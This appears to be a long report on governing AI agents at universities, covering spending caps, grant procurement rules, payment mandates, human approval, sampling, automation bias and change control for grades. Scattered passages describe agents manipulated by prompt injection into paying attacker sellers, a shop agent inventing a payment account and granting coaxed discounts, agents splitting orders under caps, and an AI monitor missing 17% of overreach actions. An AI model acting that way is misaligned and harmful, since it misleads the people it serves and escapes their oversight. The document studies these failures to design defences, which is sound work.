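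People at Yale noticed the volume of orders in June 2020, according to NHPR's *A former Yale employee admits she stole $40 million in electronics* (2022). Petrone explained that her department was updating its equipment, and the fraud continued until an anonymous tip in August 2021. Yale said it had since worked to find and correct gaps in its financial controls, according to the Yale Daily News's *Former School of Medicine administrator pleads guilty to stealing $40 million*. An alert that the buyer can explain away is much weaker than a cap that only someone else can raise, and this applies to agents too because a language model can produce a plausible reason for almost any order.

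Petrone intended to deceive the university, but an agent could split an order without that intent, because two small orders go through when one large order fails. The same checks would catch the agent's split orders.

### Purchases on federal grants

American universities buy many of their research supplies with federal grants. These purchases must follow the Uniform Guidance, federal rules in 2 CFR 200 that require more competition between suppliers as the value of a purchase rises. Since 1 October 2025, the main thresholds have been $15,000 and $350,000, up from $10,000 and $250,000, according to CLA's *Key Considerations for Complying With Uniform Guidance Procurement Rules* (2025).

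| Value of the purchase | What the university must normally do |
|---|---|
| Up to $15,000 (a micro-purchase) | Pay a reasonable price; competing quotes are not required |
| Above $15,000, up to $350,000 | Get quotes from an adequate number of suppliers |
| Above $350,000 | Run a formal competition with sealed bids or proposals |

A university can buy without competition in some cases, such as when only one supplier can provide the item. It can also set lower thresholds, or certify itself each year for a micro-purchase threshold of up to $50,000.

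Splitting an order does not avoid these rules. The regulation, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, applies the micro-purchase threshold to the "aggregate amount" of a transaction. On a federal grant, 15 orders of $9,600 for the same tablets would be one purchase of $144,000 and would need quotes. A program that compares each order with $15,000 would let them all through unless it first groups related orders, such as all those for one kind of item in the past 30 days. The university has to choose the grouping rule, which will sometimes combine unrelated orders.

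The Uniform Guidance also requires the university to establish, document and maintain effective internal control over its grants. These controls must give reasonable assurance that the university is complying with the law and the terms of each award. Using an agent doesn't change that duty, so the university remains responsible for what the agent buys.

Each cost must also be allowable. Among other conditions, it has to be necessary and reasonable for the grant's work, allocable to that grant, and adequately documented. Some of this can be written as deterministic checks. Before an agent places an order, ordinary code can confirm that:

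- the date falls within the grant's budget period;
- the grant has enough money left;
- the required quotes are attached;
- the supplier is not on the government's list of excluded companies;
- the item is not one that grants cannot normally pay for, such as alcohol.

Code can compare the price of the gloves with the last price the university paid, but a large increase may be reasonable during a shortage, and code cannot establish that the research needs the gloves. If two grants split the $900 order 60/40, code can check that $540 and $360 add up to $900, but someone who knows the laboratory has to judge whether the split reflects how the researchers use the gloves.

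### Mandates that a shop can check

A university's gateway can enforce its limits on orders that pass through it, but an outside shop cannot see those limits. A payment mandate is meant to solve this. It is a signed statement of what a person has authorised an agent to buy, and the shop and the payment companies can verify it.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. The protocol uses two linked mandates. The checkout mandate covers the goods and goes to the merchant, while the payment mandate covers the money and goes to the companies that handle the payment. Either mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, covering one exact purchase.

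If the lab manager wants an agent to buy the gloves while she is away, the process would run as follows:

1. The agent drafts two open mandates. They allow 20 boxes of a particular glove, from either of two suppliers, for at most $950 and before Friday.
2. A screen controlled by ordinary code, not by a language model, shows the manager these terms. She confirms her identity and approves them, and the system signs the mandates.
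3. The agent chooses a supplier, which signs the contents and price of the basket.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that basket with its own key and sends them with the open ones.
5. The company that holds the manager's payment details checks the price and the payee. The supplier checks the goods.
6. If everything matches, the payment goes ahead and both sides issue signed receipts.

If the agent puts 200 boxes in the basket, the supplier must refuse the order because the quantity doesn't match what the manager approved, even if the price is below $950. This check is stricter than a spending limit, but it doesn't help if the manager approves 200 boxes in step 2.

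AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every language model as a potential attacker and requires the checks to run in deterministic code. A manipulated agent could still choose the worse of the two suppliers, but it couldn't pay a third supplier.

The current version, 0.2, covers the four kinds of limit unevenly. It has a maximum for each payment and a list of permitted payees, but no separate total for each payee. It has no category limit either, but a buyer who knows what she wants can use the list of acceptable items, which is more precise. The cumulative budget covers the whole life of a mandate, so a university that wanted a daily cap would have to issue a new mandate each day or define its own limit, which the protocol permits.

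A university should check two details before relying on AP2. First, the documentation defines the maximum for a payment in cents, yet one of its examples gives the figure as 100.50. If one program writes 5000 to mean $50 and another reads it as $5,000, the limit is a hundred times too high. A test order just above the intended limit would reveal this. Second, AP2 forbids the agent's software from approving several purchases at once under the same open mandate, but it permits payment companies to reject the extra ones without requiring them to. The university should ask its provider whether it rejects them.

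A signed mandate is also good evidence of what the manager authorised. It does not determine who bears the cost when an agent makes a poor purchase within the mandate's terms, because AP2 leaves dispute handling to others.

### What was available in late 2026

These schemes were still developing. Google donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body (*We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*). In April 2026 the Alliance announced that a working group would develop specifications from AP2 and from Verifiable Intent, Mastercard's method for recording what a buyer has authorised.

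Cumulative limits are particularly hard to enforce on card payments. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* describes a consumer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. A fourth purchase might exceed that total even though the card details are valid and the shop has done nothing wrong. EMVCo, which sets technical standards for payment cards, has drafted a framework for a record of the buyer's instructions that payment companies could share. The draft was "by no means a final set of rules", according to Digital Transactions' *EMVCo’s Effort to Reinforce Trust in Card-Based Agentic Commerce* (2026), and EMVCo took comments on it until 30 September. Even a finished version might not cover orders that the university pays by invoice, so the university should keep the running total in its own finance system.

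Agent Pay for Machines, which Mastercard launched for businesses in June (Mastercard, 2026), comes closest to what a university would need. A business gives its agent credentials and sets permitted purchases and spending limits, and the product enforces both when the agent pays. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a completed pilot in Singapore in which an agent bought digital services within limits set by a business. It also reports a live consumer purchase of a cup of coffee.

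Mastercard said on its third-quarter 2026 earnings call that agentic shopping was in its "early days" and that volumes were not yet significant, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership*. Visa extended its testing programme to merchants and payment processors in November, with more than 140 participants, Business News This Week's *Visa Advances Global Agentic Commerce* reports.

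A simpler option is a virtual card, a separate card number that a bank can issue for one purpose with its own limits. It needs no new protocol, and the bank can refuse a payment above the limit. The bank usually sees the merchant and the amount but not the items, so it couldn't tell whether the agent bought gloves or tablets from the same shop. Mastercard regards virtual card numbers as an interim step towards its own system and does not support one-time numbers as a solution, but it has a commercial interest in that view.

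Documented uses of purchasing agents at universities are very hard to find. Burley saw only background systems in 2025, and the card networks' pilots involved consumers and businesses.

### Agents that ran a shop and agents that went shopping

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The sharpest drop came when the agent bought a batch of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. It also let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time it told people to pay into an account it had made up.

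Purchase limits would have done little to prevent most of these problems. The agent lost money mainly through many small, poor decisions, and preventing those requires other deterministic checks, such as refusing any sale below cost. A fixed payment account would have solved the problem of the invented account.

In a second phase, which Anthropic reported on in December 2025, it used newer models, gave the agent better tools for tracking stock and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money on its sales. Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, but this agent was less useful. It approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. When *The Wall Street Journal* hosted a version of the shop, its journalists persuaded the agents to give away stock, and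 the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt.

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, a simulation also from 2025, 100 customer agents chose and paid for goods and services from 300 business agents. The customer agents tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Microsoft also had some sellers try to manipulate the buyers. When these sellers used prompt injection, three of the models, including GPT-4o, sent all their payments to them. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack in the test.

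A list of approved suppliers would have stopped payments to unknown sellers, whereas a cap on the amount would not have changed where that money went. A check that three quotes are attached, like the one for larger purchases on federal grants, would prevent an agent from taking the first offer without getting others. All the models in these experiments are now old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current agents. A better reason not to rely on the model is that results varied between models in the same test, and a vendor can replace the model inside a university's agent.

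### What the agent itself costs to run

An agent spends money even when it buys nothing. AI companies often charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes, and an agent may reread the whole history of a job at every step. Suppose that each step adds 1,000 words to the history. Over 100 steps the model reads:

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 5.05 million words

Over 200 steps, the agent reads 20.1 million words. At an invented price of $4 per million words, doubling the job from 100 to 200 steps raises its cost from about $20 to about $80. Many providers charge less for text the model has already read, but the cost of a long job still grows faster than its length.

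The exposure formula works here too, with the cost per step in place of the limit per order. If an agent can't open a supplier's website and retries once a minute at 50 cents a time, the retries cost $1,860 over the same 62-hour weekend. A cap of $20 per job would stop the agent after 40 attempts. The university should test that the cap does this, because some budget settings only send a warning when spending passes the chosen amount.

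A hard stop can leave a job unfinished, for example with 130 of 200 invoices processed. The program that runs the agent should therefore reserve enough of the budget to finish the current invoice and list the remaining ones.

The agent's running costs need their own cap because they may never appear in the purchasing total. The gloves are charged to the lab's budget, while the model bill may go to the IT department at the end of the month. If the agent can also buy digital services, as in Mastercard's pilot, the category limit should exclude computing and AI services unless the agent's task requires them. Otherwise, an agent that reached its cap on running costs could buy more capacity from another supplier.

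## Human approval and separation of duties

Coded rules such as spending caps and permission scopes can't determine, for example, whether a laboratory needs the gloves its agent tries to order, or whether an essay deserves the mark an agent proposes. A university can hold those actions until a person approves them. But that person can click "Approve" in a second without studying the evidence, and the log will look the same as if they had studied it.

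### What makes an approval a real check

An approval is a real check if the person who gives it:

- sees the evidence for the action, from a source other than the agent;
- has enough time to examine it;
- has the authority to make the decision;
- can refuse without penalty;
- did not make the request.

Many approval screens don't show the approver any evidence independent of the agent. Suppose Rivera wrote 78 on an essay's cover sheet and her agent read it as 87. A screen that shows "mark on sheet: 87, mark to enter: 87" looks fine because the agent supplied both numbers. Rivera would catch the error only if the screen showed an image of the sheet beside the proposed mark. Her approval should also apply only to that mark for that student, so that the gateway refuses the request if the agent changes either afterwards.

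*Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (Borchers, Viberg and Kizilcec, 2026), a paper about how students and software share decisions, defines authority by who can initiate, veto or override an action. It treats keeping a "human in the loop" as a design feature that doesn't settle who has authority. For example, a teaching assistant who must click through 200 marks but can't send any of them back has no authority, despite being in the loop.

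An approver may not feel free to refuse a request, even when the system allows it. Smith gives the example of an academic who is told to use their judgement about a plagiarism detector's output while under pressure to be consistent. An approver who must write a paragraph to refuse a request but nothing to accept it is under similar pressure. Unanswered requests should expire, because if they went ahead after 24 hours, a request could be approved while the approver was away on a week's holiday.

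The last condition, separation of duties, applies differently to marks and to money. When Rivera checks the marks her own agent entered, there is no second decision-maker. Universities mostly accept this for ordinary marks because they already let an instructor decide them alone. A purchase request from the lab manager's agent counts as the manager's own, so someone else has to approve it.

### How long it takes to check 200 marks

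Rivera's agent proposes 200 marks. Checking them takes about 33 minutes at ten seconds each, or ten hours at three minutes each.

Rivera can compare a handwritten 78 with a typed 87 in ten seconds, so if the agent only copies marks she has already decided, she can check all of them between two classes. Judging whether an essay deserved a 78 takes longer. In three minutes she can skim a short essay and read the agent's reasons, which would catch a mark that is badly wrong but probably not one that is 5 points too high. If marking an essay properly takes 15 minutes, marking them all again herself takes 50 hours, and the agent saves her no time.

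A university can use timestamps to detect approvals given too quickly for a proper review. If an instructor approves 200 AI-proposed essay marks in 12 minutes, she spent an average of under four seconds on each and can't have read the essays. A longer gap doesn't prove that she read them, because she may have been doing something else.

### What a sample can find

Checking a sample takes less time, but it misses more than people tend to expect. Suppose 5 of the 200 marks are wrong and Rivera checks 10 at random. The chance that all 10 are correct is the chance that all 5 wrong marks fall among the 190 she doesn't check:

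(190 × 189 × 188 × 187 × 186) ÷ (200 × 199 × 198 × 197 × 196) ≈ 0.77

She therefore has about a 23% chance of finding at least one error. This assumes that she recognises an error whenever she sees one. Larger samples do better, but slowly:

| Marks checked | Chance of finding at least one of 5 errors | Time at three minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 30 minutes |
| 50 | 77% | 2.5 hours |
| 90 | 95% | 4.5 hours |
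| 200 | 100% | 10 hours |

Finding one error also leaves the other four in place, unless the university requires a check of the whole batch after any error in the sample.

Sampling is much better at catching faults that affect many records than faults that affect a few. If the agent slips a row halfway down a class list of 200 and gets 100 marks wrong, a sample of 10 will include at least one wrong mark 99.9% of the time. A clean sample of 10 is therefore good evidence against a large-scale fault, but only weak evidence that any particular student's mark is correct.

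Rivera can improve the odds of finding an error by choosing some of the marks to check deliberately. If the midterm marks are already in, ordinary code can flag every essay mark that differs from the student's midterm mark by 20 points or more. This would catch the 78 that became an 87, because that student scored 65 on the midterm, 22 points below the wrong mark and 13 below the right one. The code would also flag students who had simply improved, and it would miss a 78 that became a 79. Rivera should still check a random sample as well, because the flags only find the kinds of error someone anticipated.

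Some universities already sample marking for other reasons. Under the University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading*, samples of AI-supported marking go to external examiners (academics from other universities who review standards) when the work counts towards the final degree. This checks whether the marking is sound overall, which sampling is well suited to do.

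### Whether people catch a machine's errors

The arithmetic above assumes an attentive reviewer. For decades, researchers have measured automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had an automated aid that flagged events requiring a response. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students using it missed the event 41% of the time. Students without the aid missed 3% of the same events, although both groups had the same instruments.

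Experts also defer to incorrect AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. If marking is similar, Rivera is a less reliable approver than she thinks, and a new teaching assistant is much less reliable than Rivera.

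Marking may be different, and the research on AI-assisted marking is less discouraging. Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring*, found that novice graders who had a language model's scores and feedback came close to the accuracy of experts. But this result concerns average accuracy and doesn't establish that graders catch wrong suggestions. A grader who follows a mostly reliable model will do well on average and still pass on most of its mistakes.

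The Chronicle of Higher Education cites a survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities in which 11% of faculty used AI in grading to some extent. The Chronicle expects that number to grow as course platforms add grading tools.

The best-known approval figure for agents comes from software development. Anthropic (2026) reported in *Claude Code auto mode* that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the agent's permission requests. A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users click without reading, though people often cite it as proof. If 5 of 200 requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 97.5% of the 200. To interpret an approval rate, you need to know how many requests deserved refusal.

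In Yan's experiment, people who had put off their decisions later approved most of the agent's overreach. This is better evidence because the researcher knew which actions were overreach.

A university can run the same kind of test on its own approvers by planting errors. Over a term, the gateway could add ten deliberately wrong marks to an instructor's queue and block them from reaching the gradebook even if she approves them. She would know that this will happen but not when. If she catches six, her catch rate is roughly 60%, and about two in five real errors would get through. Ten errors give only a rough estimate for one instructor, but results from a whole department would be quite informative. I expect some instructors would resent the test, and the university should use the results to improve the approval screen rather than to rank staff.

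### Who holds authority over a grade

An approver needs the authority to decide, and for grades that person is usually the instructor. *Contours of Academic Freedom*, from the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), describes a strong presumption that a faculty member's grades are conclusive. Under this guidance, administrators should not unilaterally substitute their own judgement. A student can appeal against a prejudiced or capricious grade, and the appeal may change the grade over the instructor's objection, but faculty should conduct the review and authorise the change. *Academic Freedom in the Assignment of Student Grades*, from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), takes a similar position.

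A university's own rules can differ from these professional associations' positions. Under Missouri State University's *Course Grade Resolution and Appeal*, a unit leader, dean or provost may also authorise a grade change. Whoever does so must notify the people involved and send a written authorisation to the registrar.

Emir Phillips taught business law at Lincoln University, also in Missouri, in 2024–25 and gave failing grades for plagiarism. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Phillips, 2025), his request for a hearing at the US Supreme Court, he alleges that the student conduct office replaced those grades without telling him first and had no authority to grade. By his account, one student failed after submitting a final exam made up almost entirely of AI-generated text, and Phillips later found in the gradebook that the F had become a D.

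Legal Insurrection's *Lincoln University Prof Claims School Changed His Students’ Grades Without Asking* (2025), a post on a conservative blog, quotes a newspaper article in which Phillips writes that the grades were changed through the back end of the learning management system. He also writes that a faculty committee found he had followed procedure, and that the university put him on leave after he objected.

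All of this is his account. He says that when he complained, he was told the system was working as intended. The university asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the claim failed even if the alleged facts were true. The judge agreed in May 2025, and an appeals court affirmed the decision that November, so neither court tested the facts. According to Phillips, the judge accepted that the student handbook gave faculty the authority to grade in dishonesty cases, but held that a professor has no constitutional right to insist on a particular grade.

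*A Court Case Analysis Of Administrative Versus Faculty Grading Rights* reviews several other American court decisions that let administrators change grades that faculty had assigned. According to Phillips, a federal appeals court held in *Parate v. Isibor* (1989) that a university may correct its own transcript but may not force the professor to sign off on the new grade.

At Lincoln, back-end access let someone change a grade regardless of what the handbook said about who had the authority to do so. An AI agent with an administrator's credentials would have the same access, though nobody alleges that an agent changed the grades at Lincoln. The distinction in *Parate* is also a sensible rule for agents. If a dean has the power to change a grade and uses an agent to do it, the record should name the dean, and the agent should never enter the change under Rivera's name.

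### What universities reserve to people

Universities' own guidance on agents mostly asks for human review of important actions, but the lists of actions differ.

Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* tells staff to require confirmation before an agent makes purchases, deletes things, sends messages, publishes content, changes permissions or deploys code. The list doesn't include changing a mark, although the guide mentions an agent that misreads a spreadsheet and updates records incorrectly. It also recommends dry runs, starting with small batches, and verification "proportional to impact".

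The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* covers grades more clearly. This early release, which the university updated on 31 August 2026, requires human oversight of high-impact actions, including data changes, financial actions and system changes. It treats an agent's actions as those of the person who authorised it, and suggests that staff reconsider using an agent if they can't oversee it effectively. The guidance doesn't specify whether one approval can cover a batch. Entering 200 marks involves 200 data changes, and an instructor could reasonably read the rule as requiring one approval for the whole batch or one for each mark.

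The University of Melbourne's *Using AI for student assessment and feedback* makes staff responsible for any judgement that AI helped them reach, and requires them to review the output of any AI system used for assessment or feedback. Because the rule applies to academic judgements, it covers a program that only suggests marks, which Stanford's list of actions would miss. But an agent that copies marks an instructor has already decided makes no academic judgement, so Vermont's rule about data changes fits it better.

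A university with both kinds of agent needs both kinds of rule.

### What European law expects of the person

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a grading system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. Under the same article, the overseer should also remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

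Neither article requires a person to approve every mark. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and that rule doesn't extend to education. Awareness of automation bias may be the weakest of the remedies, because a radiologist can know about the bias and still follow a wrong suggestion.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision.

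A university takes a legal risk if it relies on one click by an instructor to keep a grade outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers "solely" automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice increased that risk in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had calculated a score for how likely someone was to repay a loan. A bank refused the loan, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

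The case involved a score that one company passed to another, so it differs from that of an instructor using a grading program within one university, but the reasoning still seems to apply. If a program proposes final grades and instructors accept 199 of every 200 within seconds, a student could argue that the program decided the grades. European data protection regulators had already advised that token human involvement doesn't count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. The effects of a failed degree are very probably significant enough to qualify, though those of one homework mark probably aren't.

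### The American rule on student aid

American law requires universities in the federal student aid programmes to separate the duties of authorising payments and disbursing funds, so that no office does both for the same student. eCFR's *Standards of administrative capability* reproduces the regulation, 34 CFR 668.16, which gives the example of dividing these duties between two "organizationally independent individuals" who are not members of the same family and do not together exercise substantial control over the institution.

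The financial aid office usually decides how much aid a student should receive, and the business office pays it. The U.S. Department of Education's *A School's Financial Management Systems* warns that automation can make it unclear who is responsible for functions that the law keeps separate, and calls this perhaps the most critical challenge of automated systems.

An agent could easily undermine the separation between the office that sets awards and the office that pays them. Suppose a university gives one agent access to both offices' systems to clear a backlog at the start of term. The agent misreads a student's enrolment, raises the award from $3,000 to $6,000, and pays the difference a minute later. Each office's system records a valid action, but nobody independent checked the award before the agent paid the difference.

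Two agents, one for each office, would be better, provided each office controls its own. If one IT administrator can edit both agents' instructions and permissions, that administrator can authorise a payment through one and release it through the other. The rule doesn't require a person to click on every payment, and aid offices have long paid in automated batches. But it describes the separation in terms of offices and individuals, so a university would take a real risk by telling an auditor that two copies of the same program were independent.

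### Can a second AI agent be the second approver?

There is a serious case for using a second agent as the approver instead of a person. The agent can check all 200 marks as carefully at the end as at the start, doesn't skip the evidence when time is short, and costs little. If the human approver is a budget holder who accepts everything, replacing that approval with a competent machine check might well reduce errors.

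The main argument against having a second agent check the first is that both may make the same mistakes. Suppose the first agent gets 5 marks in 200 wrong and the second catches 80% of errors, whatever their cause. On average, one error would remain. But if 4 of the 5 come from handwriting that both models misread in the same way, at least 4 would remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of tests, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Using a different company's model helps less than you would hope, because the more accurate models tended to share errors even across companies.

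Text that misleads the first agent can also mislead the second. For example, a prompt injection in a student's essay may mislead both agents if they both read the essay.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the coding agent's actions in place of the user. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. This makes it a useful but imperfect filter, possibly better than a tired person. The lenient second agent in Project Vend was much worse.

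Authority is a separate problem that better models won't solve. The AAUP wants faculty to authorise grade changes, and the student-aid rule refers to individuals. A budget holder can lose their job over a bad approval, which gives them a reason to check orders before approving them. When a model approves a bad order, the accountable person is whoever decided to let the model approve orders, and they never saw the order in question.

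A second agent is useful as a reviewer that can refuse a request or send it to a person, but it shouldn't supply the second approval where a rule requires one. Where no rule requires a second person, such as when an agent first enters marks that Rivera has already decided, a second agent could replace some of her checking by reading the cover sheets separately. It should read them before it sees the first agent's marks, because otherwise it may just agree with them.

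### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Nobody can carefully approve everything an agent does, and an approver who has to confirm trivial actions will have less attention for the others. The university therefore has to decide which actions need a person's approval, based mainly on how much harm a wrong action would do and how easily someone could undo it before the harm occurs.

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
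|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | Automatic: saving draft feedback that students can't see yet | Sampled: sending a routine reminder about a deadline |
| **High stakes** | Sampled: entering essay marks that the instructor has decided and not yet released | Individually approved: changing a posted grade, or ordering a made-to-order instrument |

An action counts as easy to undo only if someone is likely to notice the error in time. A wrong mark in a hidden gradebook takes seconds to correct, but that is little help if nobody checks the marks before they are released.

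The approval an action needs can depend on its timing and scale. Changing a 70 to a 74 is a small correction before the grade is released, but may require a formal grade change once the registrar has posted the final grade. An agent that may send one reminder automatically might need approval to send 5,000. For purchases, the spending limits already set most of the approval thresholds.

When an agent proposes marks by its own judgement and they count towards a grade, the instructor should approve each one, even while the marks are easy to undo. The instructor hasn't decided those marks yet, so checking only a sample of 10 would leave 190 students with grades that no one with authority had considered. Reviewing all 200 essays at three minutes each would take Rivera ten hours. If she doesn't have that much time, she could decide the marks herself and use the agent to draft feedback.

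Ordinary code should assign each request to an approval category, using the type of action, the amount of money, the number of records and whether the grade is already posted. The agent shouldn't choose the category, because it could avoid approval by describing a grade change as a routine correction. The code should send any request it doesn't recognise to a person.

Approval requirements should also change with experience. A person could approve each of a new agent's actions except drafts, then switch to checking a sample after, say, 500 entries without an error. An agent that gets 1 entry in 200 wrong still has about an 8% chance of producing 500 correct ones in a row, so this record is weaker evidence than it may seem. The agent should return to individual approval if its model is updated or a later sample contains an error. After an error, individual approval should continue until someone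 has found the cause.

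## Change control for official records and for the agents themselves

To return an agent to individual approval after a model update, someone at the university must know that the vendor has updated the model. Change control should ensure that they do. It applies separately to official records and to agents. An official record, such as a posted final grade, should change rarely, and only when someone with authority over it decides to change it. An agent's model, instructions, tools, permissions and connected systems may change every few weeks, and each change can affect every mark or order that the agent handles afterwards.

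### How a posted grade changes

Suppose nobody noticed that Rivera's agent had entered 87 instead of 78. The student's total came to 75.8, and the registrar posted a C in May. In June, Rivera finds the cover sheet. The correct total is 72.2, a C minus.

She can no longer just type over the mark and has to file a grade change. The details differ between universities, but an agent could help with most steps of a typical procedure:

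| Step | What an agent may prepare | What it may not complete |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the error | A list of posted grades that don't match the cover sheets | The decision that a mismatch is an error |
| 2. Request the change | A draft form with the old grade, the new grade, the reason and the evidence | Submitting the form in the instructor's name |
| 3. Approve or refuse | A note of any missing documents | The decision |
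| 4. Post the new grade | Nothing | Writing to the SIS |
| 5. Tell the student | A draft message, including how to appeal | Sending it before the registrar has posted the grade |
| 6. Follow up | A list of transcripts and of aid or probation decisions that used the old grade | Changing any of those decisions |

For this, the agent needs permission to read the gradebook and save a draft, but not to write to the SIS. Once the department head has approved the form, a short program can copy the new grade into the SIS. Using an agent for that step would only add the chance that it writes something else.

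A browser agent working in Rivera's session could press the submit button in step 2, so the form should require her to log in again with her second factor at submission.

### Correction by a new entry

If the registrar's system replaces the C with a C minus and keeps no record of the earlier grade, a transcript the student ordered for a graduate school on 25 May will be genuine but disagree with the university's record. Someone checking it could reasonably suspect a forgery.

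A safer system adds a new entry that points to the old one (again an illustration, not a product's format):

```
entry 9001 | student 4417 | C       | posted 18 May
entry 9377 | student 4417 | C minus | posted 9 June | replaces 9001
           | reason: essay mark 78 entered as 87
           | requested by M. Rivera | approved by department head
```

The student's current grade is the entry that no later entry has replaced. New transcripts show only the C minus, but the registrar's staff can still see that the C was official for 22 days.

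Accountants have long corrected their books this way. If the university charges the $900 glove order to the wrong grant, the accounts office leaves the original charge in place, credits $900 to that grant and charges $900 to the right one. Both new entries refer to the original.

A student may one day need to prove that an F was a mistake, so the system permanently keeps the wrong grade after it is corrected. Students may object to this, which is a fair reason to restrict who can see replaced entries, but not to delete them.

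### Undoing a bulk error

Restoring a backup to undo a large mistake usually destroys correct changes along with the wrong ones. Suppose one version of an exam had a faulty question, and the department tells an agent to give 3 extra points to the 80 students who took that version. The agent gives them to all 200 students. Nobody notices for two days, during which Rivera re-marks 7 of the 120 exams that should not have received the points. Restoring a backup from before the error would remove the 120 wrong additions, but also the 80 correct ones and Rivera's 7 new marks.

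If every entry carries the number of the batch that wrote it, ordinary code can do better:

1. An administrator suspends the agent, so that it can't add to the problem.
2. The code lists the batch's 200 entries and sets aside the 80 correct ones.
3. For each of the other 120, it compares the current mark with the mark the agent wrote.
4. In 113 cases they match, and the code adds a linked entry that restores the earlier mark.
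5. In the 7 cases that Rivera has changed since, the code leaves the mark alone and sends it to her.

Subtracting 3 points from everyone would not work for those 7. If the agent raised a 64 to 67 and Rivera then re-marked the exam at 71, only she knows whether the 71 includes the extra 3 points.

The repair is also a bulk change, so someone should approve it and test it on a few records first. At Alberta, the corrected scores counted as late attempts and triggered automatic deductions. A trial on five students would probably reveal a side effect like that. The repair also can't undo actions people took based on the wrong marks, such as sending a warning letter, so the code should list every student whose letter grade or pass/fail result changed while the error stood.

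### Changing the agent

Universities can manage changes to the agent itself using SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls. Its configuration management (CM) family covers keeping track of how a system is set up and controlling changes to it. The approved set-up is called the baseline. For Rivera's agent, the baseline would include the exact model, the text of its instructions, its tools, its permission rule and the systems it can reach.

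The central control is CM-3, reproduced in CSF Tools' *CM-3*. It requires an organisation to decide which types of change it controls, review each proposed change, approve or reject it, document the decision, carry out approved changes, keep records of them and monitor the whole process. For example, a department might propose adding the line "round half marks up" to the agent's instructions.

1. Someone requests the change and gives a reason. A line of text may not look like a change to a system, so the university has to state beforehand that edits to an agent's instructions need a request.
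2. The agent's owner assesses the impact, which is control CM-4. If 60 of the 200 essays have half marks, each of those marks will rise by 0.5, and the student's course total by 0.2. A student on 72.9 would move to 73.1 and get a C instead of a C minus. Texas A&M University's *CM-4 Security Impact Analysis* tells the people responsible for a system to document the possible security impact before they change it. A grading agent needs the same document for the impact on marks.
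3. Someone tests the new instructions in a separate environment, which Open Security Architecture lists as an enhancement to CM-4. The test course must have no connection to the live gradebook.
4. A person with authority over the matter approves it. Rounding affects grades, so that is Rivera or her department. If the change were a new connection to another system, the IT office would have to approve it too.
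5. The owner releases the change in stages, perhaps to 10 essays, then 50, then the rest, and checks the marks after each stage. The marks should stay hidden until the last stage, because otherwise some students would see rounded marks while others did not.
6. If a stage goes wrong, the owner restores the previous instructions. This only works if the university has kept them, as control CM-2(3) requires.
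7. After the release, someone verifies that the affected controls still work. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE* gives this as CM-4(2). For Rivera's agent, the test could be a request to change a final grade in a dummy course, which the gateway should still refuse.

Rolling back the agent leaves its existing marks unchanged. If the new instructions ran for a day before step 6, the university still has to correct that day's wrongly rounded marks as a bulk error.

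Following the catalogue doesn't guarantee that a university can do all of this. NIST rates systems by the harm a failure could cause, and myctrl.tools' *CM Configuration Management* shows that NIST calls for keeping earlier configurations only for systems rated moderate or high. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Configuration Management (CM)* (2025) lists 12 controls, including change control, testing and impact analysis, but not that one. A campus could therefore meet its own list in full without keeping an agent's earlier instructions.

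### A hypothetical model replacement

A new model is harder to assess than a line of instructions, because nobody can read the difference. The university has to measure it.

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes exam marks and a vendor plans to replace the model inside it. The pass mark is 50. The university takes 200 scripts from last year, removes the marks written on them, and has both the old and new models mark every script.

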